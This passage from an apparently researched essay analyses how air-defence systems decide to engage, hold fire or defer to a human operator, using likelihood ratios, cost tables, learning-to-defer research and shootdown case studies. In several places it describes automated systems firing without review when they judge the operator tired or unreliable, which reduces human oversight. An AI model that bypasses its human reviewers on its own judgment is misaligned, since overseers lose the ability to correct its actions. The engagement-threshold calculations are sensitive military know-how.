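With costs of 100, 20 and 2, the cost terms are 49 and 1/9. If one unidentified aircraft in ten is hostile, there are nine non-hostile aircraft for each hostile one, so the unit engages when the likelihood ratio exceeds 441 and holds when it is below 1. The silent aircraft in the earlier example had a ratio of 16, so the unit defers to the operator. If only 20 in 1,000 are hostile, the thresholds rise to 2,401 and about 5.4. The unit still defers on the silent aircraft, but it would need evidence more than five times as strong as before to engage.

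This form lets different people supply different parts of the rule. Engineers can measure how often friendly and hostile aircraft produce each sensor result, intelligence staff can estimate the mix of aircraft, and commanders can set the costs.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, also supports ranking evidence by its likelihood ratio. It shows that for any given rate of one error, a test based on this ratio has the lowest possible rate of the other. No other ranking of the same evidence can therefore catch more hostile aircraft for a given share of friendly aircraft fired on. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) extends the lemma to abstention, using a ratio that compares correct predictions with incorrect ones. According to the paper, the true ratio is not accessible in practice, so a real system has to approximate it.

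Pietraszek finds the same thresholds on a ROC curve, which plots the share of hostile aircraft that a classifier catches against the share of non-hostile aircraft that it wrongly calls hostile, as the classifier's threshold moves from strict to lenient. The slope at any point is the likelihood ratio there. The designer finds the point where the slope equals the engagement threshold and the point where it equals the holding threshold, and the unit defers on aircraft whose scores fall between the two points. This suits a unit that has trial results but no model of how its sensors work.

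### Ralston's four sensors and five labels

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked through an entire identification system in this way. He wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, for the American military body responsible for joint air and missile defence. Units at the time mostly had verbal rules, which might allow engagement only if a visual or radar identification indicated a hostile aircraft and no other source indicated a friend. Ralston argued that such rules contain hidden assumptions about the cost of errors and the number of friends in the area, and he wanted to make those assumptions explicit.

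His example has four sources of evidence. One is an electronic challenge, which an aircraft either answers or doesn't. The others are automatic recognition that needs no cooperation from the aircraft, visual observation, and a network that shares track data between units. Each of these three can indicate a friend, indicate a hostile or leave the matter open. Ralston chose all the probabilities arbitrarily and did not base them on any real equipment. The strongest evidence of hostility from each source is as follows:

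| Source | Result | Probability if friend | Probability if hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic challenge | No reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Automatic recognition | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Visual observation | Hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Track data network | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |

The challenge has two possible results and each of the other three sources has three, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations, which Ralston calls states. If the sources err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the highest ratio any aircraft can reach is 2.25 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 270.

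There are about 10^16 ways to label each state either hostile or friend. Ralston avoids searching through them by ranking the states by likelihood ratio. He starts with a rule that never declares anything hostile, then adds states to the hostile set one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, until the rule declares everything hostile. This produces 55 rules, and no other rule for the same sensors can catch more hostile aircraft than one of these without also endangering more friends. The ranking depends only on the sensors, while costs and priors determine how far down the list to go.

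Ralston's cost table uses five labels rather than actions. The labels come from a system in development for Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based air-defence system, and run from "hostile" through "unknown-assume enemy", "unknown evaluated" and "unknown-assume friend" to "friend". Generally, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement. His costs are also arbitrary, and he assigns the highest cost to calling a friend hostile.

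Writing c(label | identity) for the cost of giving a label to an aircraft of a certain identity, the threshold for "hostile" is:

prior odds of friend × [c(hostile | friend) − c(assume enemy | friend)] / [c(assume enemy | hostile) − c(hostile | hostile)]

The numerator is the extra harm of calling a friend "hostile" rather than "assume enemy". The denominator is the extra harm of calling a hostile aircraft "assume enemy" rather than "hostile". Both are positive, but the scanned copy of Ralston's paper reverses the two terms of the denominator, which would make the threshold negative, so a minus sign appears to have dropped out. With "assume enemy" in place of deferral, the formula is the same as the earlier one with (F − d)/d.

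Three more thresholds separate the remaining labels. Comparing neighbouring labels works only if the thresholds fall steadily from "hostile" to "friend". If two thresholds cross, the label between them never has the lowest expected cost, just as deferring never does once its band has vanished.

#### What the costs produce

In the main case 90 per cent of unidentified aircraft are friends. The prior odds of a friend are 9, the cost term is also 9, and the threshold for "hostile" is a likelihood ratio of 81. The other three thresholds are 6.3, 1.8 and 0.9. Aircraft then receive the labels in these proportions:

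| Label | Friends | Hostiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.06% | 12.83% |
| Unknown-assume enemy | 4.41% | 64.70% |
| Unknown evaluated | 2.36% | 6.47% |
| Unknown-assume friend | 4.91% | 7.29% |
| Friend | 88.26% | 8.73% |

Only two of the 54 states exceed 81. In both, the aircraft has not answered the challenge, and automatic recognition and visual observation both indicate a hostile. The network also indicates a hostile in one state and is inconclusive in the other.

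Of 10,000 unidentified aircraft, 1,000 would be hostile. The system would label 128 of these as hostile, along with about five friendly aircraft. It would label another 647 hostile aircraft and nearly 400 friendly ones as "assume enemy". A unit could hardly fire on a group in which almost four in ten aircraft are on its own side, so the label works much like a deferral, and someone still has to deal with more than 1,000 aircraft. Ralston's costs can account for that work only through the cost assigned to "assume enemy".

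With 99 per cent friends, the prior odds rise to 99 and the threshold to 891. The strongest possible evidence has a ratio of 270, so the system never declares anything hostile. Ralston suggests that this could happen after several days of a successful air campaign, and he accepts "never engage" as an appropriate rule in that case. With his costs, the system can no longer engage once friends outnumber hostile aircraft by 30 to 1, which is about 97 per cent friends.

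The illustrative costs of 100, 20 and 2 are stricter still. When 90 per cent of the aircraft are non-hostile, they set the likelihood-ratio threshold at 441, so a unit with Ralston's four sensors would never fire. Its strongest evidence would give a posterior probability of about 0.97, just below the 0.98 required. Someone who chose these costs without checking the sensors might believe that they allowed engagement in clear cases.

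Ralston also reports a more threatening case, in which half the aircraft are hostile and calling a hostile aircraft "friend" costs as much as calling a friend "hostile". Many more states now lead to a "hostile" label. If the other costs stay the same, this is entirely because the larger share of hostile aircraft lowers the threshold for that label from 81 to 9. Ralston presents the change in cost as more significant, but the cost of calling a hostile aircraft "friend" doesn't appear in his formula for that threshold. Raising it only makes the system slower to call an aircraft a friend. At a threshold of 9, his sensor figures imply that the system would call about 56 per cent of hostiles and 1.6 per cent of friends hostile.

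#### More sensors, and sensors that repeat each other

Better evidence can make engagement possible again without any change in the costs. Ralston adds three sources: whether the aircraft follows airspace procedures, where it took off, and whether anyone has seen it act in a hostile way. Although none is especially reliable, adding them cuts the share of friends called hostile from about 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent when the rule is set to catch half of all hostile aircraft. The highest possible likelihood ratio rises from 270 to 9,900, above the 891 needed when 99 per cent of the aircraft are friends.

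These gains depend on the sources being independent. Ralston acknowledges that a network report may come from an earlier visual sighting or electronic identification, but he treats this correlation as negligible to keep the example simple. Suppose the network's hostile report only repeats the same visual sighting. Its factor of 4 then adds no evidence, and the true ratio for the strongest state falls from 270 to 67.5. That is below the threshold of 81, so the system would declare the aircraft hostile even though the evidence didn't justify it under the system's assigned costs.

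#### A 1 per cent limit on errors

Ralston includes a variant that needs no costs. The system may call at most 1 per cent of friends hostile and at most 1 per cent of hostiles friendly. It declares the ranked states hostile, starting from the most hostile, until the probability of wrongly calling a friend hostile reaches the limit. It then works from the friendly end until the probability of wrongly calling a hostile friendly reaches the limit. The states in between are non-declarations. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study a modern version of this problem, in which a classifier learns from data to abstain as rarely as possible while keeping the error rate in each class below its own limit.

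With Ralston's sensor figures, the system can correctly identify about 49 per cent of hostiles and 62 per cent of friends within the limits. It leaves half of the hostiles and more than a third of the friends unidentified. Ralston concludes that even mediocre sensors can meet strict limits, but only with frequent non-declarations.

The variant identifies 49 per cent of hostile aircraft, compared with 13 per cent for the cost-based rule, but it also labels about 16 times as many friends hostile. Its limit applies to the share of friends that it mislabels, not to the share of "hostile" labels that are wrong, so it does not account for how common friends are. When 90 per cent of aircraft are friends, about 15 per cent of those that it labels hostile are friends. When 99 per cent are friends, that share rises to about two thirds, while the cost-based rule labels no aircraft hostile.

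#### Civilians counted as friends

Ralston's model has only two true identities, and he counts neutrals as friends. Civilians therefore have no separate cost, so the model can't reproduce engaging in one case and deferring in the other at a probability of 0.985.

Merging friendly and civilian aircraft into one non-hostile group can also distort the evidence. In the earlier example, 45 of 900 non-hostile aircraft failed to answer the challenge, and silence had a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose that 100 of the 900 are airliners without the military equipment needed to reply. All 100 stay silent, as do 40 of the 800 friends, and the likelihood ratio of silence falls to about 5. The probability that a silent aircraft is hostile drops from 0.64 to 0.36, and the probability that it is an airliner is 0.45. The equipment performs as before on friendly and hostile aircraft, so a sensor table based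 only on measurements of allied aircraft would not show this change.

NATO's standard identification process can include the missing column. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider, 2000) describes a prototype in a German air-defence control centre. The prototype followed a draft of the standard and used a separate loss table for each combination of circumstances, such as the state of alert. It recommended the decision with the lowest expected loss. *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (Bodenmüller, 2018) presents a loss table with six columns, which divide own, enemy and non-aligned forces into civil and military. Bodenmüller notes that a system usually weighs the losses, although it could simply apply a threshold to the most likely identity.

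The rows in Bodenmüller's table, like those in Ralston's paper, are labels such as "suspect" and "hostile" rather than actions, so whoever fills in the figures has to know how units will act on each label. The table uses symbols instead of numbers for the losses and does not show how much worse it should be to engage an airliner than a friendly fighter.

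## The cost of handing the decision to a human operator

The illustrative deferral cost of 2 was based on an operator who always decides correctly. Real operators make mistakes, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, so a realistic deferral cost must include the operator's errors as well as the work of reviewing the case. The time spent on review adds a further cost when an aircraft is close, but we assume for now that the aircraft is far enough away for the delay not to matter.

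### Review cost plus operator error

Let r be the cost of the review, a the share of non-hostile aircraft that the operator engages, and b the share of hostile aircraft that the operator misses. With F and M as before, deferring has these expected costs:

- r + a × F if the aircraft is not hostile.
- r + b × M if the aircraft is hostile.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* uses the same sum, but with one error rate for both kinds of case. Air defence needs a separate rate for each because the errors have such different costs.

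Suppose that a review costs 0.5, mostly in attention taken away from other aircraft, and that an accurate operator engages 3 per cent of friends and misses 10 per cent of hostiles. With F at 100 and M at 20, deferring costs 3.5 for a friend and 2.5 for a hostile, and operator errors account for most of both figures. Under the rule for unequal deferral costs, the unit engages when the odds that the aircraft is hostile exceed 96.5/2.5, or 38.6, and holds fire when the odds are below 3.5/17.5, or 0.2. In terms of the probability that the aircraft is hostile, the deferral band runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

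These error rates may be too optimistic, because a machine defers cases with thin or contradictory evidence, which people also find hard. The table adds a weaker operator, who gets 30 per cent of both kinds wrong, and a perfect one for comparison.

| Operator | Cost of deferring a friend | Cost of deferring a hostile | Hold below | Engage above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.995 |
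| Accurate (3% and 10% errors) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Weaker (30% errors on both) | 30.5 | 6.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The silent aircraft from the earlier example, with a 0.64 probability of being hostile, falls inside the band for the accurate operator. Deferring to that operator has an expected cost of 2.9, compared with 12.8 for holding fire. Deferring to the weaker operator has an expected cost of 15.1, so the unit should hold fire without asking.

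A change in the operator's habits can also affect what the machine does by itself. Suppose the accurate operator becomes hesitant after a fratricide, engaging only 1 per cent of friends but missing 40 per cent of hostiles. Deferring a hostile aircraft now costs 8.5, and the machine's engagement threshold falls from 0.97 to 0.92. The machine would then fire at some aircraft it used to refer to the operator, because the operator has become too likely to miss a hostile one. A commander who had told operators to be more careful would probably not expect the machine to fire at more aircraft by itself.

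### How accurate the operator has to be

Deferring is worthwhile at some probability as long as a + b + r/F + r/M is less than 1. Here the last two terms add up to 0.03, so the operator's two error rates, a and b, must total less than 0.97. An operator who decides by tossing a coin has error rates that total 1, so deferring to them is never worthwhile. An operator with almost any real skill meets the condition, but the range of probabilities where deferring is worthwhile may still be too narrow to be useful.

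For a particular aircraft, the operator has to do better than the machine's best action. If the operator has the same error rate for friends and hostiles, the highest rate at which deferring still pays depends on the posterior:

| Probability of being hostile | Machine's best action | Its expected cost | Highest useful operator error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Hold | 6.0 | 7% |
| 0.64 | Hold | 12.8 | 25% |
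| 0.83 | Hold | 16.6 | 48% |
| 0.95 | Engage | 5.0 | 19% |
| 0.97 | Engage | 3.0 | 11% |

When the probability that a target is hostile is near 0.83, engaging and holding fire are almost equally bad, so even a poor operator helps. At 0.30, the machine would hold fire anyway, and an operator who wrongly engages one friend in ten does more harm than good.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, human review still saved money at the standard settings if reviewers erred in fewer than 18 per cent of cases. That limit applies to a particular mix of cases and treats a missed positive as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a military unit would have to calculate its own limit.

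All these figures also assume that the operator has extra information or interprets the data better than the machine. An operator who has the same data as the machine and reasons perfectly will reach the same probability of 0.64 and hold fire. Deferring then adds a cost of 0.5 without changing the decision. It is worthwhile when the operator has a camera, a radio or a flight plan that the machine can't use, or is better at reading the same data. If a faulty transponder misleads both the operator and the machine, the operator's error rate on the affected aircraft will be much higher than the average.

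### When reviews are scarce

Nobody knows exactly what a minute of an operator's attention is worth, so a designer can fix the number of reviews instead. Muric and Minton (2026) do this in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work funded by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. They search for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within a review budget. In their simulations of 10,000 cases, the benefit of extra reviews shrank as the budget grew. Their real-world example was a system that matches records, not one that identifies targets.

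Muric and Minton assume that the reviewer is always right and that every review costs the same. They made the first assumption to isolate the effects of the thresholds, the budget and the machine's scores. They leave imperfect reviewers and unequal error costs to later work. For a weapon, these omissions change which cases a person should review.

Muric and Minton point out that if all errors cost the same, the best cases to review are those closest to a probability of 0.5. But with costs of 100 and 20, a perfect review saves 10 for an aircraft at 0.5 and 16.6 for one at 0.83, before subtracting the cost of the review. Sending the weaker operator an aircraft at 0.83 still saves about 6.5, but sending one at 0.5 adds 8 to the expected cost, so a unit that used its few reviews on the aircraft nearest 0.5 would do worse with this operator than with no review at all.

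A budget must also match what the operators can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* models human review as a queue, which grows without limit if cases arrive faster than people can finish them. Suppose 60 unidentified aircraft appear in an hour and the machine defers 40 per cent of them. That makes 24 reviews, but an operator who needs three minutes for each can complete only 20. The designer can raise r until the band is narrow enough to produce no more than 20 cases. The value of r at that point is an estimate of what a review is worth when operators are short of time.

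### Learning to defer

An operator may be excellent at recognising helicopters on camera but poor at telling distant fast jets apart. Two average error rates do not show that difference. Learning-to-defer methods train a system on an operator's past decisions to estimate which cases that operator handles better than the machine. Madras and colleagues proposed the approach in 2018. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced a training formula whose minimum gives the best classifier and the best deferral rule together.

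Under the general rule in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026), the system defers when the machine's expected loss on a case exceeds the operator's by at least the cost of asking. For the silent aircraft, the machine's best action costs 12.8. The accurate operator's errors cost 2.4 on average, and the difference of 10.4 is far more than the 0.5 cost of a review, so the system defers. The weaker operator's errors cost 14.6, so the machine keeps the case.

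Much of the research uses a simpler rule that counts every error equally and charges nothing for a review. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set it out in the form that Mozannar and Sontag gave it: defer when the operator's chance of being right is at least as high as the machine's highest posterior. With unequal costs, this rule can be wrong in both directions:

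- At 0.64, the weaker operator is right 70 per cent of the time, so the simple rule defers. Holding fire would cost less.
- At 0.97, the accurate operator is right about 90 per cent of the time, so the simple rule lets the machine fire. Deferring would cost 2.5, compared with 3 for engaging.

The second mistake is more worrying because the operator's errors at 0.97 are mostly missed hostiles, while the machine's are all friends mistaken for hostiles. Buyers of a system with learned deferral should ask which loss its designers minimised. Soen and colleagues' rule accepts any loss, but their exact guarantee for the training method covers only equal error costs.

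Soen and colleagues leave an existing classifier unchanged and train only the part that decides when to defer. They can then vary how often the system defers without retraining, which helps when operators become busier. Accommodating a new cost for fratricide is harder because the error costs are built into the loss used to train the deferral part.

The larger obstacle is a lack of data. Training requires many records of what the sensors showed, what the operator decided and what the object really was. Hospitals and websites can collect many such records, but an air-defence unit may never learn the true identity of an aircraft it let pass. Its records also become less useful when the crew or equipment changes.

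### Operators who tire

An operator's error rate may change during a shift, even if it was measured well. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 per cent early in the morning to 71.70 per cent late in the morning. The result may not carry over to air-defence operators, but if the share of friends that an operator engages rose by the same 11 percentage points, the cost of deferring a friend would rise by 11, about three times the entire 3.5 in the example.

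Mou and colleagues train systems to track such changes. One version learns how the operator's accuracy usually varies over a session and also uses whether the operator got recent deferred cases right. On chest X-rays, it raised the combined performance of machine and operator from 0.792 to 0.836, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what to expect in a real clinic.

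They also replayed the actual answers of three people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern over time. In the simulated version of this test, removing all feedback on the person's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, but feedback mattered more when the person departed from the pattern.

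The system gets feedback on the operator's accuracy only from cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired operator, it can't detect that the operator has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. With a real aircraft, that would mean knowingly choosing the action with the higher expected cost, so an exercise is a better place to do it.

Operator fatigue can also change the machine's decision. Suppose an aircraft has a 0.93 probability of being hostile. With the accurate operator, deferring has an expected cost of 2.6 and engaging has an expected cost of 7, so the machine defers. If fatigue raises both of the operator's error rates to 30 per cent, the expected cost of deferring rises to 8.2 and the machine fires, with a 7 per cent chance of hitting a friend. Firing has the lowest expected cost of the available choices, but bringing in a fresh operator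 would reduce the expected cost to 2.6 again. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can reduce human oversight when it estimates that the expert is unreliable, and they want the expert to be able to override the system.

### Experiments with identification aids

The values of a and b have to come from observing people. The closest experiments gave people an aid that suggested an identity, then counted their mistakes.

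For *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech thesis that the Army Research Laboratory published, Kogler (2003) had twelve military police fire live ammunition from M16A2 rifles at pop-up targets on an Army range. A simulated identification aid on the rifle was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. Each scenario had 10 threat targets in tiger-stripe camouflage and 5 friendly targets in the standard pattern. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 per cent of the light, and the darkest were close to dusk.

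The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot (p < 0.001). The goggles also affected it (p = 0.002), and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly changed the number of threats missed, and using the aid caused no practical increase in reaction time. In the cost table, a less reliable aid changed *a* but had no detectable effect on *b*. If that holds elsewhere, the cost of deferring a friend is the first figure to revise when an operator's aid becomes unreliable. With only twelve people, though, Kogler could easily have missed a moderate effect on missed threats.

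People also tend to trust an aid too much. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 college students looked at 226 slides of terrain and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Some had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. The rate of misuse (relying on the aid too much) was 0.27, compared with 0.13 for disuse (relying on it too little). Misuse was more common at every level of reliability. An operator who sees the machine's tentative answer may therefore repeat its mistakes, in which case operator error rates measured without the machine would be too low.

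Wang, Jamieson, Hollands and Neyedli studied telling people how reliable the aid is as a possible remedy. This information matters most for aids that identify friendly soldiers by querying their transponders, because a missing reply can mean an enemy or a broken transponder. A person who doesn't know how often transponders fail has no sound way to decide how much weight to give a missing reply.

None of this work measures the operator's accuracy on the cases that a machine would defer, which is the quantity a deferral rule needs most. Kogler's soldiers and the students judged every target, including the easy ones. Suppose an operator makes no mistakes on nine in ten friendly targets and engages 30 per cent of the rest. The overall error rate is 3 per cent, the same as the accurate operator's. If the machine handles the easy nine-tenths itself and defers only the rest, the formula should use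 30 per cent.

Two thirds of Kogler's targets were threats, and people who expect mostly threats may shoot more readily than air defence operators whose unidentified aircraft are mostly friendly. His targets were either friendly or hostile, so the experiment gives no error rate for civilians.

A more useful trial would run the machine first, on recorded or staged cases with known identities, and give operators only the cases the machine deferred. The operators would be as busy and tired as they would be on duty, and their errors would be counted separately for friends, civilians and hostiles. The trial would need many cases, because an operator who makes no mistakes on 100 deferred friends could still have a true error rate of about 3 per cent. If each error on a friend has a cost of 100, that error rate alone adds 3 to the expected cost of deferring a friend.

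## Why delay costs more as an air or missile threat approaches

A fixed deferral cost of 2 can't be right for both a distant aircraft and a missile due to arrive in 70 seconds, because the correct cost depends on how many chances to fire remain.

### The time available

Radar beams travel in almost straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects until they are close. From a height h, the distance to the horizon is √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards, and engineers usually allow for this by using a radius one third larger than the true one, about 8,495 km. This puts the horizon 16 km from a ship's radar 15 metres above the water and 9.2 km from a missile flying at 5 metres. The radar can first detect the missile when they are about 25 km apart, the sum of these two distances.

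A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 25 km in about 84 seconds. At 1,000 metres per second it takes 25 seconds. Using a taller mast to raise the radar from 15 to 30 metres adds only 22 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 7 against the faster one.

Other threats allow more time. MIT OpenCourseWare course slides on the Patriot air-defence system (2004) give flight times for two Iraqi ballistic missiles. The drone in the table is an illustrative example, assumed to fly at 50 metres per second and at the same height as the sea-skimming missiles.

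| Object | Time available |
|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile, 1,000 m/s | 25 seconds from the radar horizon |
| Sea-skimming missile, 300 m/s | 84 seconds from the radar horizon |
| Al Samoud ballistic missile | 3–4 minutes from launch |
| Al Hussein ballistic missile | 6–7 minutes from launch |
| Slow drone, 50 m/s | More than 8 minutes from the radar horizon |

A battery that detects a ballistic missile partway through its flight has less time than the table shows. Most drones fly higher than 5 metres, so radar usually detects them sooner.

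The crew can't spend all of this time deciding, because they must first track the object and the interceptor needs time to reach it. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that an Iranian crew in 2020 tried to notify its command of a target within 30 seconds of detecting it, a reasonable figure for tracking and assessing an object. The interceptor's flight time can be estimated from a 1992 accident in which the American carrier *Saratoga* mistakenly fired two Sea Sparrow missiles at a Turkish warship about three miles away. They struck after 17 seconds and killed five sailors, according to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*. Their average speed was therefore roughly 300 metres per second, the same as the slower missile in the table. An interceptor flying at that speed would meet the slower missile halfway, so each shot would use half of the time left.

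Suppose that the crew also needs 5 seconds to see whether a shot has hit. The engagement then runs as follows:

1. The ship detects the missile with 84 seconds left, spends 30 seconds on tracking and assessment, and fires with 54 seconds left.
2. The interceptor reaches the missile with 27 seconds left. If it misses, the ship fires again with 22 seconds left.
3. The second interceptor reaches the missile with 11 seconds left. If that also misses, the ship fires a third time with 6 seconds left and the interceptor meets the missile about 900 metres away.

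The ship therefore has three engagement opportunities, or chances to fire at an incoming object and see the result before it arrives. If the crew defers the decision and waits another 30 seconds for an answer, the ship can fire only twice, with 24 and 7 seconds left. If the crew then asks again and waits another 30 seconds, the missile arrives before the answer.

A crew this slow would never get to fire at the missile flying at 1,000 metres per second. The ship needs a faster interceptor, a faster decision or a response its commander chose in advance.

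### How the cost rises

Let k be the probability that one shot succeeds, n the number of engagement opportunities left, and M the cost of a missed threat. If the shots succeed or fail independently, a hostile missile gets through all of them with probability (1 − k)^n. Losing one opportunity raises this probability to (1 − k)^(n − 1), an increase of k(1 − k)^(n − 1), and so costs M × k(1 − k)^(n − 1).

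With k at 0.8, losing one of three opportunities costs 3.2 per cent of M. Losing one of the remaining two costs 16 per cent and losing the last costs 80 per cent, so each loss costs five times as much as the one before.

Assume that deferring uses exactly one opportunity, reveals the object's true identity and costs nothing if the object is friendly, and that engaging a friend still costs F. The unit should then fire immediately when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M × k(1 − k)^(n − 1). The table gives the result for F = 100, with M at its usual value of 20 and at 500, an illustrative figure for a missile aimed at a crewed ship.

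| Opportunities left | Cost of deferring a hostile, M = 20 | Fire above | Cost of deferring a hostile, M = 500 | Fire above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.994 | 16 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.969 | 80 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.862 | 400 | 0.20 |

With M at 20, the unit should be nearly certain before firing when it has three chances left, and at least 86 per cent sure at the last one. The last threshold is slightly higher than the 83 per cent that applied earlier when no operator was available, because a shot now fails one time in five and is therefore worth less.

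With M at 500, the ship's threshold at its last opportunity is 0.20, so it should fire at an object that is four times as likely to be friendly as hostile. This follows from the costs, but a commander who sees it written out may decide that 500 was too high or 100 too low. The deferral cost depends as much on what the missile could hit as on the time left. With three opportunities left and M at 500, the threshold is the same as at the last opportunity with M at 20, because deferring costs 16 in both cases.

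The assumptions make deferral look better than it is. Each review by the accurate operator described earlier uses attention valued at 0.5, and the operator makes some mistakes. Including both costs lowers the first two thresholds for M = 20 to about 0.97 and 0.95. A deferral can also use up more than one opportunity. In the sea-skimming example, the second 30-second deferral used up both remaining opportunities, so it cost 96 per cent of M instead of 16 per cent.

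The formula also simplifies by treating shots as independent. If interceptors tend to miss for a shared reason, such as a manoeuvre that defeats all of them, a second shot is worth less than the formula implies, and the cost of losing one of two shots is less than 16 per cent of M. A unit's own firing trials are a better source for these figures than a single value of k.

### Why the threshold falls before the last chance

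Statisticians study this kind of choice as sequential testing, in which an observer collects evidence step by step and must decide when to stop. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu (2007) showed that when the observer does not know exactly when time will run out, the strength of evidence required for a decision should fall steadily as time passes, for a large class of such deadlines. An air-defence unit faces a similar problem because it can only estimate when its last chance to fire will pass. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) cites their paper and treats a related problem, in which an uncertain reward is available only until a random deadline.

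A deadline alone isn't enough to make the threshold fall gradually. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) considers a test with a fixed limit on false alarms and a reward for detecting an effect at any time up to a known deadline. When the measurements follow a normal distribution, the best such test always waits until the deadline to announce a detection, because later measurements could still reverse the result.

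The air-defence model behaves the same way if k is 1. A unit whose interceptors never miss loses nothing by deferring while it has at least two chances left, so it should wait until the last one. In practice, the threshold falls earlier because interceptors can miss, and an early shot leaves time for another. A designer therefore needs the interceptor's success rate as much as the deadline to set the deferral cost.

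### When no answer comes

At the last opportunity to fire, deferring to the operator has the same result as holding fire, because the operator's answer arrives too late to use. The system needs a timeout default, the action it takes if the operator has not answered by then. Holding fire by default endangers the people under attack if the object is a missile, while firing by default endangers the people aboard if it is an aircraft.

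If an object has a 0.64 probability of being hostile and M is 20, holding fire at the last opportunity has an expected cost of 10.2 and firing has an expected cost of 36, so the default should be to hold. If M is 500, the expected cost of holding rises to 256, so the default should be to fire. No single default is right for both values of M, but a system that tracks the posterior can apply the last threshold in the table when time runs out.

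A fixed default is simpler to teach and enforce, and it can have large effects. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries were under a permanent order not to fire at aircraft. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of *Who Goes There*, reports that they shot down no friendly aircraft, even though many flew through Army air-defence areas by mistake. The batteries also played essentially no part in defence against aircraft. This was acceptable in a war where coalition fighters controlled the air, but the order would have been a poor default against an enemy with a strong air force.

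According to the same chapter, Patriot batteries couldn't positively identify hostile aircraft themselves and depended on higher headquarters for that information. In a large battle, messages about many targets could saturate the data networks and delay identification when it mattered most. A deferral that takes 10 seconds in an exercise may take 40 in an attack, so its cost should be estimated from tests with the network under load. An enemy who can jam the network can also control when the default applies.

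The US Navy uses a different default. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers, describes it in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* as "command by negation". A ship responsible for air defence acts on its own judgment, and its shot goes ahead unless the admiral or the officer standing in for him overrules it.

### Real deadlines and imagined ones

Three investigated shootdowns help test the model. None of the aircraft was a threat, so none imposed a deadline. A fair test of each crew's reasoning is how much time they would have had if the suspected threat had been real, and whether they used it.

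#### The Tornado in 2003

On 22 March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic challenge, probably because of a power failure that its crew couldn't see.

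The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, because the missile they suspected would then have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed them. But the inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would then have had the same effect as deferring the decision, without anyone having to answer a call. This fits the model's assumption that delay reveals identity, even though the battery had little access to anyone who could help. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

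US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The fault lay largely in the assumptions built into those rules and the computer. The British inquiry criticised the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile as too broad, because they covered weapons worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

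A cost table could have made the same mistake by using one figure for every missed missile. The MIT slides compare the thousands of deaths that could follow from not firing with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. That ratio may be right for a ballistic missile with a chemical warhead. An anti-radiation missile aimed at one battery could not kill thousands, so the table should assign a much lower cost to missing it.

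The ratio of friendly to enemy objects in the sky makes firing early even harder to justify. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a campaign with some 41,000 coalition sorties, and put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. If that ratio had applied to the object on the screen, even the last threshold for M = 500 would have required a likelihood ratio above 1,000, and Ralston's four sensors could reach only 270. An object diving at a battery is more likely to be hostile than a randomly chosen sortie, so 4,000 to 1 overstates the odds that it was friendly. Still, the Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in this war, so a missing reply was weak evidence that an object was hostile.

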